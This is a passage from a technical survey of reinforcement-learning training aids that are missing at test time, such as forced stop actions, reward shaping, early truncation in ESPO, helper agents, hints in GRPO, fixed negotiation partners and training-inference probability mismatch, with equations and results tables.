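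If the reward check is too slow to run at every step, the agent may have to learn to predict its result from a limited number of trials. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) analyses this problem for masks that block invalid actions, such as design changes that need a long simulation to verify. It assumes that a linear score with $d$ unknown weights determines whether an action is valid, and that each attempt reveals the exact score. An agent that never repeats an avoidable mistake then makes at most $d$ invalid attempts, because each one removes uncertainty about the weights in a new direction. This bound doesn't directly apply to stopping, because a failed stop reveals only that the state was wrong, not by how much.

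### Removing the stop action from the policy

Another approach is to penalize each step, so that the agent weighs the penalty against what it can still gain. The X-ray scanner in *Dynamic Angle Selection in X-Ray CT* (2025) chooses among 181 actions, which are 180 angles and stop. It learns to stop when another X-ray would improve the picture by less than the penalty for taking it. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (Russo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also treats stopping as an extra action, but its proved equation for the best achievable value can be rearranged to show that a suitable change to the reward would make the stop action unnecessary.

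Their agents gather information, for example by sampling soil to find where the copper concentration peaks. Let $g(s)$ be the reward for stopping in state $s$ and $c$ the cost of each further step. In their setting, the state is everything observed so far and $g$ is the probability that the agent's best answer is good enough. Without discounting, the best achievable value satisfies

$$V(s) = \max\Big\{\, g(s),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[-c + V(s')\big] \Big\}$$

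Subtracting $g(s)$ from both sides and writing $W(s) = V(s) - g(s)$ gives

$$W(s) = \max\Big\{\, 0,\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[-c + g(s') - g(s) + W(s')\big] \Big\}$$

Stopping now always has a value of 0, and the reward for each further action is the change in the stopping reward minus the action's cost. Stopping is therefore optimal exactly when the best value of continuing under this new reward is zero or less. So the agent can choose only among the other actions and end the episode when none of them has a positive value.

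The added term $g(s') - g(s)$ is a *potential-based* reward, which is the value of a quantity after the step minus its value before. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the classic result that adding such a term doesn't change which policies are best if the task never ends or has a permanent final state.

The 1,000-action agent receives a penalty of 0.01 per step. When it is 20 steps from a solution, continuing is worth $1 - 0.20 = 0.80$, so it should continue. In a solution state, the best it can do by continuing is to damage the work and then repair it, which is worth $-1.01 + 0.99 = -0.02$, so it should stop. If the damage is permanent, continuing is worth −1.01. An error of 0.05 in the estimated value could therefore cause a missed stop only when the damage is repairable, and the agent would then lose just 0.02.

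This result assumes that the program has access to $g$ in every training state, that the cost is fixed, that the values are exact, and that technical conditions ensure a best action exists. Most importantly for PPO, it concerns the value of continuing *as well as possible*, while PPO's value network estimates the return of the current policy. If that policy succeeds in 10% of its 20-step attempts, the estimated value of continuing would be $0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$ and the agent would stop at once, even though a better policy could earn 0.80. Ordinary PPO also doesn't estimate the value of each action separately, so it would need an additional network.

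Russo and colleagues keep the stop action. They train a network with one output for the value of stopping and another for the value of continuing, and the agent stops when the value of stopping is at least as high. Because the simulator contains the right answer, the program can calculate a target for the stopping output at every recorded step, whether or not the agent stopped there. The network can therefore learn the value of stopping without forced stops, even when the agent rarely stops. In the copper task, the agents reached the 90% accuracy target in regions they hadn't seen in training.

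*Lifted State Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on models that revise their own answers, gives a stricter condition. Stopping is at least as good as continuing if no later step on any possible path gains more than it costs. The damage-and-repair example fails this condition because the repair gains 1 and costs 0.01, but stopping is still the right choice there.

### Choosing a remedy

The classification loss looks like the best remedy to try first for an agent that trains with PPO and forced stops, because the program already has the labels and the loss works with any of the three ratios. A final training phase without forcing can then adapt the building actions to the policy's own stop rate. The other remedies make more sense if the user can supply something extra at test time.

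| Remedy | What it needs in training | What it needs at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing that fades to zero | reward check at every step, a schedule and a final phase without forcing | the policy alone |
| Classification loss on the stop action | reward check in solved and unfinished states | the policy alone |
| Separate stopping classifier | the same labels and an extra network or output | the classifier and a threshold |
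| Predicted mask | the true mask, also used as labels | the mask classifier |
| Visual stopping rule | no change to training | a goal image, a model that outlines the object and two thresholds |
| Shaped reward without a stop action | the reward for stopping in every state and a cost per step | accurate estimates of the value of continuing |

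## Other training aids that are absent at test time

Forcing the stop action changes what the agent does. Other training aids that are absent at test time shorten the episode, supply extra information or fix the behaviour of the other players. How much performance drops when an aid is removed depends heavily on whether the policy was ever trained under test conditions.

| What the aid alters | Example | Practice under test conditions |
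|---|---|---|
| Actions | stop forced in every solution state | none in solution states |
| Actions | a helper that acts less and less often | yes, towards the end |
| Actions | a shrinking list of allowed moves | yes, while the list is complete |
| Episode length | cutting off attempts that seem to have failed | yes, in attempts that run to the end |
| Information | hints for questions the model always fails | yes, on all other questions |
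| Other players | one fixed negotiating partner | none with new partners |

### Cutting off failures

A language model that solves a mathematics problem writes its answer one token at a time, and ordinary PPO lets it write on to the end even after a fatal mistake. *ESPO* ends such attempts early. Its signal comes from how unlikely the sampled tokens were:

$$g_t = \max_a \log \pi(a \mid s_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

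This is zero when the model samples its most probable token. If that token had a probability of 0.6 and the model sampled one with 0.1 instead, $g_t$ is about 1.8. The program rescales $g_t$ by its recent average and standard deviation, then keeps a running average $z_t$ in which each new value has a weight of one tenth. It ends the attempt when

$$z_t > \beta \cdot \max(V(s_t),\ 0.2)$$

The limit is therefore higher in more promising states. With $\beta = 2$, the limit is 1.0 where the estimated value is 0.5, and 0.4 where the estimated value is 0.2 or less. The program adjusts $\beta$ to cut off about a quarter of all attempts, but it cuts off none at the start of training, when the value estimates are still unreliable.

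A truncated attempt scores −1 at its last token, and PPO treats it like any other finished episode. Across three sets of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 59.09%, compared with 57.03% under ordinary PPO, and used 13% fewer training tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 73.17%, compared with 71.20% under ordinary PPO.

Shorter attempts alone don't explain the gain. When the researchers cut off the larger model's attempts at random, at the same rate, it scored 42.4% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The full method scored 46.3% and ordinary PPO 45.25%. Random cuts presumably gave −1 to many good attempts, which put this control at a disadvantage. But the method also scored below ordinary PPO without the value estimate in the stopping rule (44.8%) or without the −1 (43.7%). A one-point lead on 30 problems is small, and cutting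 attempts off seems to help only when the rule is fairly accurate.

The researchers test the model without the truncation rule. Removing a forced stop can turn successes into failures, because the agent may not stop by itself. Removing the truncation rule can instead turn failures into successes, because some attempts that it would have cut off go on to reach a correct answer. Attempts that it would not have cut off end as before. When the researchers let attempts run past the point of truncation, about 2.7% were correct but would have been cut off by the rule. If the rule was cutting off a quarter of attempts, roughly one in nine of those would have been correct.

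The model is also still trained to decide when to finish. If the rule doesn't cut off an attempt before it reaches an answer, the model itself produces the token that ends it, and PPO trains that choice as usual. But the model gets less training in recovering from a bad stretch, and its value estimates there are too low, whereas forced stops make them too high. For example, if the model would recover one time in ten from a state where the rule cuts it off, that state is worth 0.1 without the rule and −1 with it. The tests probably hide some of this gap because they sample only from the most probable tokens, which together hold 70% of the probability, and so exclude many of the unlikely tokens that trigger the rule.

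### A helper that withdraws

In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained a main agent alongside a helper on µRTS, the strategy game from their masking experiments. The main agent learns only from a sparse reward, such as one point for each combat unit it builds. The helper also earns points for intermediate steps such as harvesting. Both agents learn from the same games. The helper chooses 95% of the actions at first, and its share then falls steadily, much like gradually phasing out a forced stop.

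For the main agent, PPO's ratio divides by the probability that the acting policy gave to the action, which corresponds to the mixed ratio for forced stops. Unlike a forced-stop mask, the helper can choose any action and makes mistakes, so the main agent's training data includes bad choices as well as good ones.

In the long version, the helper dominates for 2 million steps and fades out over another 7 million. In the short version, it dominates for 0.8 million steps and fades out over another 1 million. The table gives the average sparse reward over ten runs.

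| Training | Attack the enemy | Build combat units | Beat a random opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward, no helper | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Rewards for intermediate steps | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Helper, long fade | 11.00 | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Helper, short fade | 11.00 | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Helper keeps half the actions | 11.00 | 9.67 | 0.40 |

With the short fade, the main agent did no better against the random opponent, the hardest of the three tasks, than an agent trained without a helper. On the building task, only some of the short-fade runs learned anything lasting. Skipping the update whenever a batch contained no reward raised the short fade's average on that task to 9.48 but lowered the long fade's from 8.31 to 6.96. Huang and Ontañón call the evidence for skipping these updates inconclusive.

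On the building task, a long fade left agents with the helper's habit of harvesting every resource before building anything. With the short fade and the skipped updates, performance dropped visibly as the helper withdrew, but the agent then learned to harvest and build at the same time.

In the last row of the table, the helper is never removed, so those scores apparently measure the two agents acting together rather than how well the main agent would play alone.

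### A list of allowed moves

In the chess experiments in *VAM*, the prompt lists the legal moves and, separately, the moves allowed in the current round. The model makes eight attempts at a position. If none of them finds the target move, normally the one a chess engine rates highest, the program removes the attempted moves from the allowed list and prompts the model again, for up to four rounds. For example, if eight attempts at a position with 30 legal moves produce only three different moves, the second round allows the other 27. This barely raises the odds of guessing the target move by chance, but it keeps the model from repeating the moves it chooses most often.

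During testing, the program no longer removed moves from the list, but the prompt still listed the legal moves, and the researchers report no test without a list. Models trained with the shrinking list solved more of 10,000 held-out puzzles than models trained on the same engine scores without one. The 3-billion-parameter version outperformed a 7-billion-parameter model trained the ordinary way. In full games against an engine, the models trained with the shrinking list also made smaller errors per move.

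Lifting the restriction did no visible harm, plausibly because the first round normally allows every legal move, so the model practises under test conditions on each position. The model also receives the list of allowed moves, so it can learn to behave differently with a complete list than with a short one, whereas a forced-stop mask gives the network no such cue.

Training on a fixed collection of positions led to better puzzle scores, while training on positions from games against an engine led to better play in full games.

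### Hints for hard questions

When a training method compares several attempts at the same question, the model learns nothing if they all fail. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses one such method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and adds hints only to questions where every attempt failed. A second model reads the question, one failed attempt and the reference solution, and writes four hints. The first model makes eight new attempts with each hint, and the most useful set of eight replaces the failed set.

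The update then raises the probability of a good answer given the question *and the hint*. A test supplies no hint, so any improvement has to carry over through the shared weights. To estimate how well it will, Xia and colleagues compare the probability of an answer $\tau$ to question $x$ with and without hint $h$:

$$D(\tau) = \log \pi(\tau \mid x, h) - \log \pi(\tau \mid x)$$

They call this *hint reliance*. Let $\bar{D}$ be its average over correct answers given with the hint, $p_h$ the success rate with the hint and $p_0$ the success rate without it. They prove that

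$$\bar{D} = \log\frac{p_h}{p_0} + \text{KL}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p_0 \ \ge\ p_h\, e^{-\bar{D}}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct answers the model gives with the hint and those it gives without. The inequality holds because KL can't be negative. If half of the hinted attempts succeed, an average reliance of 1 guarantees a success rate of at least 18% without the hint, while a reliance of 5 guarantees only 0.3%.

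The bound also applies to forced stops, which Xia and colleagues don't discuss. If the stop rate $q$ is the same in every solution state, a successful episode is $1/q$ times as probable with forcing as without it. So $\bar{D} = -\log q$, and the bound on the free score is the reach rate times $q$. For the earlier agent, with a reach rate of 0.9 and a stop rate of 0.05, the bound is 0.045, which equals its free score when a missed stop ruins the work.

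The second model earns reward for hints that lead to a mix of successes and failures and have low reliance. For one geometry problem, a version rewarded only for mixed results wrote a 108-word hint that set up the equations, and 38% of attempts succeeded. The full version wrote an 18-word hint that suggested a strategy, and 13% succeeded.

In practice the program divides reliance by the length of the answer, so the guarantee no longer holds. If reliance is 0.01 per token in an answer of 1,000 tokens, the total is 10. This lowers the bound by a factor of about 22,000 but lowers the hint's reward by only 3%.

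In tests without hints, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 41.1% on six sets of mathematics problems after ordinary GRPO, 42.7% after training with hints rewarded only for mixed results, and 44.2% when the reward also took reliance on the hints into account. Each training step took about 2.6 times as long with hints, so using the extra computation differently might give some of the same gain.

*QuestA* (2025) trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same data and schedule, but included partial solutions in the prompts for only one. When both were tested without partial solutions, the copy trained with them averaged 63.26 and the other averaged 60.44. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) gradually removes its hints during training, so that by the end the model reasons without them.

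Even with a hint, the model has to write the whole answer and decide when to stop. In Xia and colleagues' method, it also trains without hints on every question it sometimes gets right. Both facts probably help explain why these models did well once the hints were removed.

### A partner who never changes

A model that learns to negotiate usually practises against one fixed partner and later meets others. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, define the loss as

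$$\Delta = J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{deploy}}$$

where $J_{\text{train}}$ is the agent's average reward with its training partner and $J_{\text{deploy}}$ its average reward over the partners it meets in use. They show that $\Delta$ equals the covariance between a conversation's reward and one minus its relative likelihood with the new partners. The gap is positive when the agent earns its rewards in conversations that new partners would seldom have.

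This calculation works only if the training partner could have given any reply that a new partner might give. Permanently forced stops violate the equivalent condition, as noted earlier for the mixed ratio.

In one task, two agents divide books, hats and balls, which they value differently, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The table shows the agreement rate for agents with 9 billion parameters. The number in brackets is the agreement rate multiplied by the average value of the agreed deals, where 1 would mean getting every item every time.

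| Practice partner | With that partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Qwen model | 89.7% (0.68) | 79.4% (0.29) | 59.6% (0.19) | 56.3% (0.34) |
| Fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% (0.53) | 88.4% (0.52) | its practice partner | 46.2% (0.30) |
| A partner that also learns (first agent) | 97.4% (0.55) | 94.8% (0.56) | 98.4% (0.57) | 71.9% (0.50) |
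| A partner that also learns (second agent) | 97.4% (0.79) | 92.9% (0.63) | 92.7% (0.57) | 70.6% (0.49) |

For the agent that practised against Qwen, the expected value falls from 0.68 to an average of 0.24 with the two new partners, so $\Delta$ is about 0.44. Agreement rates understate this drop, because with GLM-5.2 the agent still closes nearly four deals in five, but on much worse terms.

The agent that practised against DeepSeek shows almost no gap with GLM-5.2, yet it reaches agreement with a copy of itself less than half the time. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent learned to exploit its practice partner. Another possible explanation is that the copy is a poor negotiator. DeepSeek V4 Pro itself reaches agreement with its own copy only 75.3% of the time. The agent may have come to depend on a capable partner to close the deal, much as a forced-stop agent depends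 on the mask to finish its work.

The agents in the last two rows trained together, each on its own reward, and sometimes faced earlier versions of each other. The first did no worse with the two new partners. The second's expected value fell from 0.79 to an average of 0.60. Its $\Delta$ is therefore about 0.19, less than half that of the agent that practised against Qwen. Both still got more from new partners than the agents with a fixed practice partner did. Training against several fixed partners didn't have the same effect. In Wang and colleagues' telephone sales task, 89.6% of simulated customers agreed to further contact in at least one of three calls when the agent's training partner also learned, compared with 84.6% when its only partner was DeepSeek and 64.2% when it practised against three fixed models.

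### When two programs disagree about a probability

Training a language model usually involves one program that generates text and another that computes gradients. Because of rounding and other details, the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. This mismatch can look like the effect of removing an aid at test time, but it occurs during training, at every update.

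*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of this mismatch by comparing vLLM, a standard program for generating responses, with one whose probabilities exactly match the training program's. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter model improved for 280 steps, and then its validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the exact match, the reward reached 0.534. In runs with a smaller model, the average disagreement between the generating and training probabilities was tiny, but the largest in a batch could approach a factor of 2.7. Limiting the weight of individual tokens and discarding whole responses with too much disagreement brought training with vLLM close to training with the exact match.

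Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models. These models use only some parts of the network for each token, and a small numerical difference can change which parts are used. The usual corrections multiply a token's gradient by $k$, the token's probability under the training program divided by its probability under the generating program. Some cap $k$, and others drop any token whose $k$ falls outside a fixed range.

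Such corrections could undo the effect of forced stopping without anyone noticing. Suppose the generating program records a forced stop with a probability of 1, and the training program computes 0.001. Then $k$ is 0.001. A correction that only caps large values of $k$ keeps this weight, so the strong push from the unmasked ratio becomes as weak as the push from the mixed ratio. A correction that only keeps actions with $k$ in a fixed range around 1 drops the forced stop altogether. Yu and colleagues don't consider forced actions, so anyone who combines the two methods should check what happens to the forced stops.

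Some disagreement is deliberate, because programs often sample only from the most likely tokens, which excludes the others as an action mask would. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a large open language model from 2025, was trained with these sampling masks preserved so that the old and current policies chose from the same tokens, according to the notes *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The masked-ratio rule applies here too. If the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.9 and one of them has 0.36, the program samples that token with a probability of 0.36/0.9 = 0.4. Without the mask in the update, its ratio would start at 0.36/0.4 = 0.9 instead of 1.

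Keeping the mask suits a model that will sample under the same limits after release. If users lift the limits, the excluded tokens become available again, and training won't have directly made the bad ones less likely.

### When a missing aid does no harm

The safest training aid is one that is removed before training ends, provided the policy keeps earning rewards without it. If the agent's stop rate is still near zero, it learns very little from a final phase without forcing. Something similar probably happened to the short-fade agents in µRTS.

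If the aid stays until the end of training, the policy still has to learn every decision it will make without the aid, and the updates have to change the probabilities it will use at test time. Truncating failures meets these requirements for the decision to finish, but forcing stops with the masked ratio does not. The training data also need to include the situations that follow the policy's own mistakes. ESPO removes some of these, mostly ones that would have ended in failure anyway, while permanent forcing removes everything that follows a missed stop.

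The aid also mustn't favour behaviour that works only when the aid is present. A hint that carries out the key step can favour such behaviour, and so can a negotiating partner with an exploitable habit. Forced stops favour it when they reward solutions that the network can't recognise.

Removing an aid that meets all these conditions should hurt performance little, and the same may be true of an aid that breaks them if the policy generalises well. But even when removing the aid does no harm, the policy can still be worse than one trained without it. Lifting the random cuts in the ESPO control couldn't have lowered that model's success rate, yet the model scored almost three points below ordinary PPO. Training with and without the aid and testing each policy both ways, as recommended earlier for forced stops, would reveal both kinds of harm.
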